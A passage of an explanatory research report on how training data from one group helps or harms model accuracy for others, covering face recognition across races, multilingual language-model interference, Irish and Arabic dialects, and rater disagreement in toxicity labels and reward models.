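When the training data included no Caucasian faces, accuracy varied less between groups than with the full set, but it was lower for all four. It fell by 3.6 points for Caucasian faces and by 1.6 to 2.6 points for the others. The other groups' own training data had not changed, so their losses show that the Caucasian faces had been a positive externality for them. The experiment does not show whether those faces were especially useful or whether 7,000 more people from any group would have helped as much.

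The losses are much larger than the standard error of each accuracy, which is about 0.3 points. The change in spread, from 0.58 to 0.44, is small enough to be due to chance, and so is the slight rise in Caucasian and Indian accuracy when the researchers removed the first 2,000 Caucasian people.

Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, left each BUPT group out of the training data in turn. Accuracy always fell most for the missing group, from 3.9 points for Indian faces to 12.7 for African faces. The other three groups also lost between 0.4 and 1.0 points every time. All 12 of these smaller losses are measured against the same baseline model, so an unusually good training run for that model would exaggerate them all. As in the earlier experiment, leaving out Caucasian faces narrowed the spread in accuracy across groups and lowered accuracy for all four. Leaving out any other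 group widened the spread.

Narrowing a gap is therefore a different aim from improving accuracy for everyone, and a developer who pursued only the first might delete data that was helping every group. Some training methods meant to be fair can also narrow gaps by lowering accuracy. A gap may still matter in its own right, for instance if one group bears most of the wrongful arrests. But removing Caucasian faces would not have protected the other groups from mistakes, because the model then made more mistakes on their faces too.

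### Other causes of the gaps

Some accuracy gaps between groups would remain even with ideal training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial systems, and its *FRTE Demographics* separates the causes of missed matches from those of false matches. Missed matches depend heavily on image quality. Poor lighting can hide the features of dark-skinned people, too much light can wash out fair-skinned people, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people from an awkward angle. False matches differ between groups even in good photographs, and one possible cause is that the training data contained too few faces from some groups.

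Hairstyles and the database a system searches can also produce gaps in accuracy between groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) points out that long hair can cover part of the face, which may raise error rates for women. If a police database contains mostly Black people, a search for a Black suspect will turn up more similar faces and so produce more false matches. More varied training data might help the model tell those faces apart, but it would not change who is in the database.

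The test set may favour one group. When Gwilliam and colleagues trained on only African and Asian faces, accuracy was still highest for Caucasian faces. Gong and colleagues could not tell whether Caucasian faces are easier to recognize in general or whether the RFW test set happens to contain easier pairs of them.

Racial labels are another weak point, since those in BUPT and RFW are based on people's nationality and automatic face-analysis software. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test set, uses people's self-declared race or colour. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that a dataset with equal numbers in each category can still be unbalanced, and proposes using continuous scores to balance it instead.

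### Can synthetic faces balance a training set?

Image generators now let researchers create as many faces from each group as they want. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, trained a recognition model on 500,000 generated images of 10,000 invented people, spread evenly across race, age and gender. They compared it with models trained on two earlier collections. For each model, they divided the highest missed-match rate of any racial group by the overall rate, so a score of 1 means that no group did worse than average. The new model averaged 1.10 across five standard tests, compared with 1.28 and 1.53 for the others.

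The new model was also less accurate overall, which makes its score harder to interpret. Suppose two equally large groups have missed-match rates of 2% and 4%. The worse rate is 1.33 times the average. If the rates rise to 20% and 22%, the ratio drops to 1.05, even though the model has become far worse for both groups. The models also differed in the size of their networks and training sets, so the even mix of faces may not explain the whole improvement.

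Generated faces can be equal in number across groups but less varied for some of them. Karpukhin and colleagues trained their generator on about 50,000 real faces, and the faces it produced for rare combinations of race and age were often so similar that the researchers had to filter out near-duplicates. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that most synthetic training sets gave lower accuracy than real ones for every racial group in RFW. Models trained on synthetic faces typically did worst on African faces, while those trained on real faces did worst on Asian faces.

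### How large are the gaps in commercial systems?

NIST's tests still show large gaps in false match rates. According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of results from March 2025, the ten best systems made, on average, about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. They made 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The most accurate system's false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Differences in missed matches were much smaller.

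These ratios are less precise for small groups, and a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. But because NIST uses one threshold for everyone, the ratios can show differences that within-group AUROC would miss.

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from training on too few faces of one group. The Federation of American Scientists also compared successive versions of leading companies' systems. Some companies reduced the ratio between groups' false-match rates within two or three years. At others, the ratio stayed the same or grew, even though the absolute difference between the rates shrank as overall accuracy improved.

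## Do languages help or harm one another, and does a larger model remove the harm?

Researchers have measured data externalities more thoroughly for languages than for any other kind of group. A sentence shows which language it is in, so nobody has to guess group labels, as people did for race in the face datasets. The web supplies billions of words in dozens of languages. Testing a language model needs no annotators either, because the model predicts the next word in unseen text, and the correct word is already there. Researchers can therefore train thousands of models on different combinations of languages and test each one on a large sample. They also vary model size far more than medical researchers do, which matters because a large enough model might learn every group's patterns without making any group worse off.

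### Model size and toxic comments

One test of this idea used groups of people instead of languages and had mixed results. Rolf and colleagues trained miniature versions of BERT, a neural network for text, to spot toxic comments about women, men, Christians and Muslims. They varied the network's depth (its number of layers) and its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each piece of text). For each group, they started with all the comments about that group and added other comments at random, and they repeated this with five random draws.

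The added comments lowered within-group AUROC in some cases. A deeper or wider network sometimes reduced the harm and sometimes increased it. For comments about women and about Muslims, the harm grew as the researchers added layers to the smallest networks.

A model that shows more harm can still be the better model for a group, because harm is measured as the drop from that model's own best score. If a small network falls from 0.80 to 0.79 and a deeper one from 0.86 to 0.84 (invented numbers), the deeper network's drop is twice as large, but it still scores higher. In the actual results, the deeper networks tended to perform better overall.

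This experiment provides little evidence about model capacity in general, because every network was trained with the same learning rate for the same number of steps. Settings that suit a small network may work poorly for a deeper one. Rolf and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about depth versus width.

### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model of fixed size helps at first but eventually makes the model worse at each of them, an effect called the "curse of multilinguality". According to *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), Arivazhagan and colleagues documented it for translation systems in 2019, and Conneau and colleagues did so for general language models in 2020. The usual explanation is that languages compete for a limited number of parameters. Others blamed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into words or pieces of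 words called tokens, because a tokenizer shared by 100 languages may split some of them badly.

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) ruled out that explanation for their own results by keeping the tokenizer for each tested language fixed. They trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. They used between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of each tested language's own text and added text from ten other languages. They then estimated how much more or less of the language's own text would have had the same effect.

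As in the clinic example, adding text from other languages helped languages with little data and harmed those with a lot. For languages with 1 million tokens, the gain was equivalent to having up to 33% more text in the same language. For languages with 1 billion tokens, the loss from adding another billion tokens from other languages was equivalent to removing 63% of their own text, or 88% in the smallest models.

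The practical harm is probably smaller than those percentages suggest. The largest model tested had only about 46 million parameters, and a model that small gains little from the last few hundred million tokens. A slight rise in its loss therefore corresponds to a large cut in data.

Similar languages helped more than dissimilar ones when a language had little text, but did slightly more harm when it had plenty. For languages with little text, similarity of grammar accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance. Also including shared vocabulary and geographic distance raised this only to 26.4%.

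### What is another language's text worth?

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied much larger models. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using text in more than 400 languages and testing on 48. Their scaling law predicts a model's loss on one language from its number of parameters, N, and an effective amount of data, D:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

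E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. For Swahili, the effective data would be

D = Swahili tokens + τ₁ · (tokens from language 1) + τ₂ · (tokens from language 2) + τ₃ · (tokens from language 3) + τ_other · (all other tokens).

Each transfer weight τ is the number of Swahili tokens that one token of another language is worth. If English had a weight of 0.05, 100 billion English tokens would count as 5 billion Swahili tokens. If its weight were negative, English text would reduce the effective amount of Swahili data. In the full law, the first pass over a text counts completely and each later pass adds less.

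The researchers tested the law on language mixtures that they had not used to fit it. The law explained 64% of the variation in loss when it included only text in the language being tested, 66% when it gave all other languages a single weight, and 82% when it gave three languages separate weights. So loss depends on which languages the other text comes from, as well as how much of it there is.

To measure the effect of a source language on a target language, Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of the target language and recorded its loss. They then trained a bilingual model on equal amounts of both languages and counted how many tokens it needed, in total, to reach the same loss. If that total is T billion, the transfer score is

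(2 × 42 − T)/42.

When T is 84, the bilingual model has trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language, as many as the monolingual model, so the source language has made no difference and the score is 0. When T is 100, the bilingual model needed 50 billion tokens of the target language instead of 42 billion, so the source language did harm and the score is (84 − 100)/42, or −0.38. A score of 1 would mean that the bilingual model needed only 42 billion tokens in total, so text in the source language was as useful as text in the target language.

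The score therefore separates the effect of adding source text from the effect of replacing target text with it. If a pair scores 0.3, for example, adding the source text to the existing data helps, but a developer with a fixed budget would get a better model of the target language by using the whole budget on that language.

### Which languages help which?

The paper presents a 38-by-38 grid of these scores, 1,406 in all excluding each language's pairing with itself, but the researchers measured at most 90 of them directly, using ten languages. To estimate the rest, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss on the others changed. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the measured scores from those changes. In cross-validation, it explained 85% of the variation.

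The ten directly measured languages all have a fair amount of text, so the estimates for languages with little text are less certain. For example, the grid shows strong interference between Urdu or Pashto and every other language, but nobody trained the bilingual models needed to confirm it.

English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the grid, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, also helped each other. The average effect was harmful, though, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script (such as the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet) and −0.39 for pairs that do not. By the formula, a bilingual model with the mean score for same-script pairs would need about 12% more target-language text than a monolingual one, and a model with the mean score for different-script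 pairs would need about 20% more. Pairs from the same language family also scored better, but the difference was smaller.

Transfer from one language to another was almost uncorrelated with transfer in the opposite direction (−0.11 across all pairs). The exceptions were mostly pairs that share both a script and a language family, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, whose two scores tended to be close.

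### How much larger must the model be?

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on 4 to 50 languages at once, with equal amounts of text from each, and fitted another law:

loss = E + a·K^φ/N^α + b·K^ψ/D^β.

K is the number of languages and D is now the number of tokens in each language. The fitted exponents were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that the model needs more capacity as languages are added, while the negative ψ means that it needs less text in each language because it also learns from text in the others.

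Suppose a developer goes from 10 languages to 40 without changing the model's size or the amount of text per language. The capacity term grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or 1.16, and the data term shrinks by a factor of 4^−0.04, or 0.95. The loss rises if the capacity term was more than about a third as large as the data term at 10 languages. Making the model larger shrinks the capacity term, so in a large enough model, adding the languages lowers the loss. But collecting more text in each language shrinks the data term, and adding languages can then raise the loss again.

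To keep the loss constant with four times as many languages while using the least computation for training, a model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text, which is 32% less text per language. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation, whereas four separate models covering ten languages each would take four times as much. By this law, pooling saves only about 4% of the training computation, and the larger model needs about 40% more computation to run on each token. The saving in text is probably more valuable, especially for languages that have little of it.

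The law may overstate how much the number of languages raises the loss. The 50-language mixture included Samoan, Oromo and other languages with much less text than the European and Asian languages in the small mixtures. Some of the extra loss might come from lower-quality text, or from repeating the same text many times, which this version of the law does not account for.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on a single language, either from scratch or starting from the model trained on 420 languages. Starting from the multilingual model gave a lower loss at first, but training from scratch gave a lower loss after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't explain why, but the result fits the general pattern that outside data help most when a group has little data of its own.

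### The Interference Matrix

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, measured every pair directly but used far smaller models. They trained a two-layer network on each of 83 languages and on each of the 3,403 possible pairs, with 1 million sentences per language. The networks learned to fill in words that the researchers had hidden. The effect of language B on language A is

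(A's loss when trained alone − A's loss when trained with B)/(A's loss when trained alone),

so a negative value means that B did harm. All but one of the roughly 6,800 effects were negative. The exception was Bosnian, which improved slightly when paired with Croatian.

The effects were strongly asymmetric. Welsh, for instance, did little harm to other languages but was harmed a lot by them. Languages interfered less when they shared a script, but belonging to the same language family made no clear difference. Germanic and Semitic languages did well with almost any partner language, while Celtic and Turkic languages did badly with most.

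Languages with little text on the web were harmed more and also did more harm to other languages, even though every language in the experiment had the same number of sentences. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the text in those languages was lower quality.

They then trained 24-layer networks on 20 million sentences per language to see whether the matrix could predict harm in larger models. The table shows accuracy, in percent, at classifying what a user wants from a short request. The columns with one added language show averages over two different partner languages.

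| Language tested | Trained alone | One low-interference language added | One high-interference language added | Four low-interference languages added | Four high-interference languages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.78 | 42.69 | 40.20 | 36.44 | 36.17 |
| Burmese | 52.89 | 50.97 | 50.21 | 46.95 | 46.47 |
| Dutch | 44.56 | 43.50 | 41.55 | 37.07 | 36.64 |

The matrix correctly predicted which partner languages would do more harm. However, adding any four languages lowered accuracy by roughly six to ten points, and which four were added made a difference of less than half a point.

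Much of that harm may come from lost training time, which was also a problem in the toxic-comment experiment. Every small network trained for 10,000 steps and every large one for 100,000, so adding a second language would roughly halve the training on the first, and adding four languages would cut it to about a fifth. A second language whose text had no effect could still get a negative value in the Interference Matrix, but it would score 0 in ATLAS.

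### Why do the two studies disagree?

The two studies agree that languages interfere with each other on average, that pairs that share a script interfere less, and that one language's effect on another often differs from the reverse effect. They disagree about closely related languages. Longpre and colleagues found that language family matters and that related languages affect each other similarly, but Alastruey and colleagues found neither.

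Training time could account for some of this. If a model learns Welsh slowly, halving the steps spent on Welsh will hurt its performance in Welsh whatever the other language is. That would make some languages seem to be harmed by every partner, as Alastruey and colleagues found, and could hide a smaller benefit from related languages.

The studies also define language families differently. ATLAS lists English, Russian and Hindi as Indo-European, while the Interference Matrix puts them in three families (Germanic, Balto-Slavic and Indo-Aryan). Comparisons within broad families may give different results from comparisons within narrow ones.

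Model size is another possible cause. A two-layer network may learn little beyond which words tend to occur together, so it could benefit from shared words but not from similar grammar. Alternatively, most of the scores in ATLAS are estimates, and the random forest may have made related languages look more alike than they are. Training large models directly on many language pairs, with the same number of target-language tokens each time, could distinguish between these explanations.

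It is also unclear why script matters. One possible explanation is that languages with the same script share many tokens, so a model can reuse what it has learned about those tokens. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Its models process text as images, so they have no tokens to share, and adding languages in a familiar script did about as much harm as adding languages in new scripts. But in Chang and colleagues' experiments, shared vocabulary added little once they had accounted for grammar.

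### Dialects of one language

As with separate languages, whether dialects help each other seems to depend on how much data each one has. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, trained speech recognizers for Irish, which has three main dialects and no standard spoken form. They began with 16 hours of speech from each dialect, plus a few hours from non-native speakers, and then added 30 hours from one dialect at a time. The table shows the percentage of words that each recognizer got wrong.

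| Speech added | Ulster speakers | Connacht speakers | Munster speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| 30 hours of Ulster | 31.0 | 28.6 | 25.8 |
| 30 hours of Connacht | 34.9 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| 30 hours of Munster | 34.5 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Every addition to the training data helped speakers of every dialect. Connacht speakers gained about as much from the other dialects as from their own, while Ulster and Munster speakers gained most from their own. The test set contained only 2.5 hours of speech, so differences of half a point mean little, but most gains were much larger. Ulster speakers had the highest error rate with every training set that contained equal amounts of speech from each dialect.

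The results look less favourable for Arabic, which has more data. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026) found that language models trained on several Arabic dialects did worse than single-dialect models on the dialects with the most text. In *GigaSpeech 3* (2026), a speech recognizer for several dialects had error rates 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points higher than single-dialect recognizers on four of five dialects, but did better on the fifth, Iraqi Arabic. The recognizers differed in vocabulary and in other parts of their training, so *GigaSpeech 3* does not present this as a controlled measurement of how the dialects affect one another.

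### What does a larger model remove?

Larger models usually reduce the harm between languages. In ATLAS, language pairs that interfered in small models had scores closer to zero in large ones, and pairs that helped each other gained a little more. The largest of the pixel models recovered all the performance that smaller ones had lost when the researchers added languages, and it beat them on every benchmark. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) attributes this to each language needing some parameters of its own, so small models run out of capacity first.

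Later training shows a similar pattern. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) further trained existing models on mathematics problems and on calling software tools, in varying numbers of languages. Adding languages generally helped or made no difference. The only clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on one of the two tasks.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, are often more optimistic about multilingual models than earlier researchers. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion tokens of other languages, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. The loss on English was 2.678 with 25 other languages and with 400.

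That result is a weak test of the curse because the researchers sampled the other languages in proportion to how much text they had, so the extra 375 languages supplied little of the training data. When they gave rare languages a larger share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707. But this change also reduced the share of German and French, which seem to help English. The loss may have risen because the model trained on less German and French, rather than because the rare languages did harm.

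The same researchers also tested the effect of adding English data separately from the effect of swapping it for data in other languages, using models of 1.1 billion parameters and 30 languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, raising English's share beyond about 40% made the model worse at the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English to them, the loss on those languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the data.

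*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test so far of the effect of model capacity. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, so it can store many more parameters with little extra computation. The researchers trained 64 versions with up to 32 experts on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, and compared models trained on the same number of tokens per language.

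Increasing the number of training languages from 12 to 200 raised the loss on the original 12. The rise was 83% smaller in a model with 32 experts than in an ordinary model that used the same number of parameters for each token. The direction of the result held when the researchers repeated the main comparison with new random starting points.

Even so, the extra capacity did not protect every language. In one representative case, Dag and colleagues restored the average loss to its level before new languages were added, but many of the original languages were still worse off. A developer who enlarges a model until its average loss recovers can therefore still do lasting harm to some languages.

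Limited capacity may not fully explain the harm. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent text needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages to keep its ideal structure. Real models fall short of that ideal by an amount that depends on their data and training as well as their size.

The quality of the text is one likely reason. In *ÜberWeb*, DatologyAI (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models, each on equal parts English and one other language. Selecting and rewriting the English text more carefully improved performance in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, concludes that the curse of multilinguality comes from correctable flaws in the data. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it only compares better English text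 with worse. It does not show whether the other language would have done better with no English at all.

The controlled experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, so nobody has shown how much harm remains in the largest models in use, which are far bigger. The benefit of a larger model may also not extend to groups other than languages. A model with enough parameters can treat Welsh differently from English because the text shows which language it is in, but extra parameters cannot help a model treat groups differently when the input does not identify them.

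## What happens when groups disagree about the right answer?

If two groups give different labels to the same input, a model that doesn't know which group it is serving has to be wrong for one of them. For example, if the groups disagree about whether a comment is toxic in 12% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 12%. More data or a larger model cannot lower that minimum. The mix of training labels only affects which group gets more of these errors.

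### Raters who disagree about toxicity

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), three pools of US raters labeled the same 25,500 news comments. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in the third as neither. Five raters from each pool scored each comment on a four-point scale. The African American pool's average score differed from the third pool's by at least one point on about 12% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's average differed by that much on nearly the same share.

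The disagreements went in both directions. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ raters called it toxic, but nobody in the third pool did. Another comment read, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five raters in the third pool called it toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did.

The 12% probably overstates the disagreement between groups, because an average of five ratings is noisy. If ratings of the same comment typically vary by about one point, two pools drawn from the same population would differ by a point or more on about 11% of comments. Goyal and colleagues found mostly small differences in their statistical tests. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. But disagreements in opposite directions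 would partly cancel out in those tests.

The researchers then trained the same type of network on each pool's labels. The network trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had the highest AUROC of the three (0.792) on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, but the lowest (0.869) on a test set of news comments. Other people had labelled both test sets, so neither result shows which network best matches the judgments of LGBTQ or African American raters.

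### How a reward model learns from choices

Preference data for chatbots raise the same problem. Many developers train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, which scores a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. To collect training data, they show raters two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater chooses X over Y = e^r(X)/(e^r(X) + e^r(Y)),

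where r(X) and r(Y) are the two scores. Only the gap between them matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

For each rating, the model scores both responses, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the rater's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, with a bigger adjustment when the model gave that choice a lower probability. If many people rate the same pair, the adjustments balance out when the predicted probability of X equals the share of ratings that favour X.

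Suppose 80% of ratings come from a group that chooses X 90% of the time, and 20% come from a group that chooses Y 90% of the time. Then 74% of the pooled ratings favor X (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). In the table, the number of minority ratings stays at 200 while the number of majority ratings grows.

| Majority ratings | Pooled preference for X | Score gap | Minority choices predicted correctly | Minority's loss |
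|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −2.20 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 50% | 0 | 50% (a tie) | 0.69 |
| 800 | 74% | 1.05 | 10% | 1.24 |
| 1,800 | 82% | 1.52 | 10% | 1.56 |

The minority's accuracy drops to 10% as soon as the majority supplies more than half the ratings, and it stays there. The minority's loss keeps rising, though, as the model becomes more confident in the majority's choice. The majority's ratings could still help the minority on pairs where the two groups agree.

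### Changing the ratio of majority to minority

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. They trained one reward model on both groups' choices and varied the ratio between the groups.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
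| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Most of the minority's loss came between 1:1 and 2:1, as expected from the illustration. The last column weights both groups equally. If the test set had the same 10:1 ratio as the training data, overall accuracy would be 68.9%, slightly higher than with equal groups, and would hide the minority's loss.

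The minority may have lost some accuracy because it had fewer ratings of its own, since the experiment varied the ratio. But a shortage of data should push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test comparisons per group and a standard error of about three points. The 48.8% could therefore be below 50% by chance, but the 42% probably means that the model learned the opposite of what the minority wanted.

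Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. For a linear reward model, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and the ones that would suit a given group is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D).

Here η is the group's share of the ratings, D is the maximum size of the features that describe a response, and ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. The bound does not shrink as ratings accumulate, but it can be very loose. In the 80/20 illustration, if the model's only parameter is the score gap, the bound for the minority is 0.32 and the actual distance is 3.24. A second result shows that a chatbot trained on the pooled scores must also fall short of the best chatbot for that group.

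The paper's proposed remedy first sorts users into groups by assigning each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refitting the models and repeating. It then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. In three tests, the resulting chatbot beat the original model in 56% to 60% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, while a chatbot trained on pooled 10:1 data won 45% or 46%. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the remedy did better than pooled training in all three.

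A minority can also lose out when the groups' wishes are compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced cheerful but long reviews, while the new method produced cheerful, short ones.

### What anonymous ratings cannot reveal

The remedy depends on knowing which ratings came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that without that information, no method can reliably rank responses by their average score across users.

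Suppose everyone in one population chooses X over Y 54.4% of the time. In another, 60% of people choose X 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 1% of the time. X wins 54.4% of comparisons in both populations, so anonymous ratings look identical. But the average score gap (X minus Y) is +0.18 in the first population, which favours X, and −0.52 in the second, which favours Y.

Two ratings from each person would distinguish the two populations. If everyone judged the pair twice, 30% of people in the first population would choose X both times, compared with 49% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use such paired ratings to estimate how much users' preferences vary, then approximately correct the training loss for that variation.

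Exact recovery is possible if someone from every type of user rates every pair. The researchers then train only on the pairs where all the types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that reaches the right answer must discard every pair with a disagreement. If four types each chose at random, that would discard seven eighths of the data. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which requires more computation and storage.

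One experiment simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on their anonymous ratings matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and training on unanimous ratings raised this to 93.9%. The comparison doesn't account for the extra labeling needed to get unanimous ratings. The researchers resampled the simulated ratings until all three types agreed, but real raters would have had to label many more pairs.

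Shirali and colleagues disagree with Chakraborty and colleagues about the goal. Choices reveal only gaps between scores, so adding five points to all of one group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged. But it could change which group looks worst off, and therefore what the max-min method does. An average avoids this problem, but it assumes that a one-point gap means the same for everyone. It also gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, which is why 40% of people outweigh the other 60% in the example above. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of goal is partly political, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

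### Whose opinions do reward models match?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven public reward models with the survey answers of 60 US demographic groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but they tended to match the same groups best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling the models to take a particular group's view did not correct the pattern.

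These results do not show that unbalanced training data caused the differences. A model whose scores barely separate the possible answers would look closest to groups whose members are evenly split, whatever data it was trained on. Having more annotators from a group may not be enough to make a model match that group's judgments either. In content moderation data, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that the model matched the judgments of the largest demographic group of annotators least.

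Pooled tests can miss a poor match with one group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a language model can stand in for human raters. On a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, four models passed against all the raters together, but three of them failed against Latinx raters. Since all three failures involve the same raters, one unusual sample could explain them.

Groups don't always disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK, chose which action was better in everyday scenarios, and their preferences were similar across demographic groups.

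### Does it help if the model knows the user?

A model that receives information about the user can give different people different answers, which removes the basic conflict. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets in which 15% of users had uncommon preferences. Its method trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one shared model to reproduce each specialist's score gaps. The shared model receives the user's identity and past choices but no group label. The table shows accuracy in percent.

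| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Given the user's identity | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Same, then trained further on minority data | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On DSP, giving the model the user's identity more than doubled the minority's accuracy and barely lowered the majority's. Further training on the minority's data alone then lowered the majority's accuracy by 29 points, so data from either group can harm performance for the other. PAFO avoided that loss but achieved only about a third of the possible gain for the minority. Two other personalized models did little or no better than the ordinary one for the minority on either dataset, so the benefit depends heavily on how a model uses information about the user.

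*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of personalization depends on how much people disagree. One of the eight simulated users in its version of Personal-LLM agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model predicted this user's choices poorly, a model trained only on the user's own choices predicted them well, and a shared personalized model fell in between. In a test with five real people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, each person agreed with the majority vote at least 81% of the time, and most personalized methods did about as well as the ordinary model.

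Real users are probably harder to predict than simulated ones, who never contradict themselves. *P-GenRM* (2026) reached 65.2% accuracy, the highest of the methods it compared, on conversations rated by real people, with each group weighted equally regardless of size.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the response that met a particular user's needs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% accuracy, and larger models were not consistently better. Adding the user's raw history lowered accuracy, but using a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely needs reversed the drop. Gemini 3 Flash's score may be too high because it also wrote the responses. Human judges also rated the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general, so a model could often choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

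Telling a model only a user's demographic group seems to help much less. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that when a small model was told to rate images from the viewpoint of, say, an Asian woman of Generation X, it matched that group's ratings only slightly better than it did without the instruction, and not consistently.

### Should a model follow each group's preferences?

One objection is that demographic groups are too diverse to have a single set of preferences. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Agreement about toxicity within gender, political and ethnic groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on a single "conservative view" would therefore still go against the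 judgments of many conservatives.

Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic responses than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' scale. How the researchers handled disagreement between raters mattered more. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority vote. Averaging the ratings into one per response reduced it by 0.229, almost as much as using every rating, so the extra ratings do not seem to be the main reason for the improvement over the majority vote. But another language model scored the toxicity, so these results cannot show which group of people would have been happier with the responses.

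Other information about a person may be more useful than demographics. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted individual raters' toxicity scores in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*. Demographics guessed from survey answers worked about as well as the real ones, which suggests that real demographics added little beyond the survey answers. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. To learn what each user wants, a developer needs users who differ in ways that would change the best response, which demographic variety doesn't guarantee.

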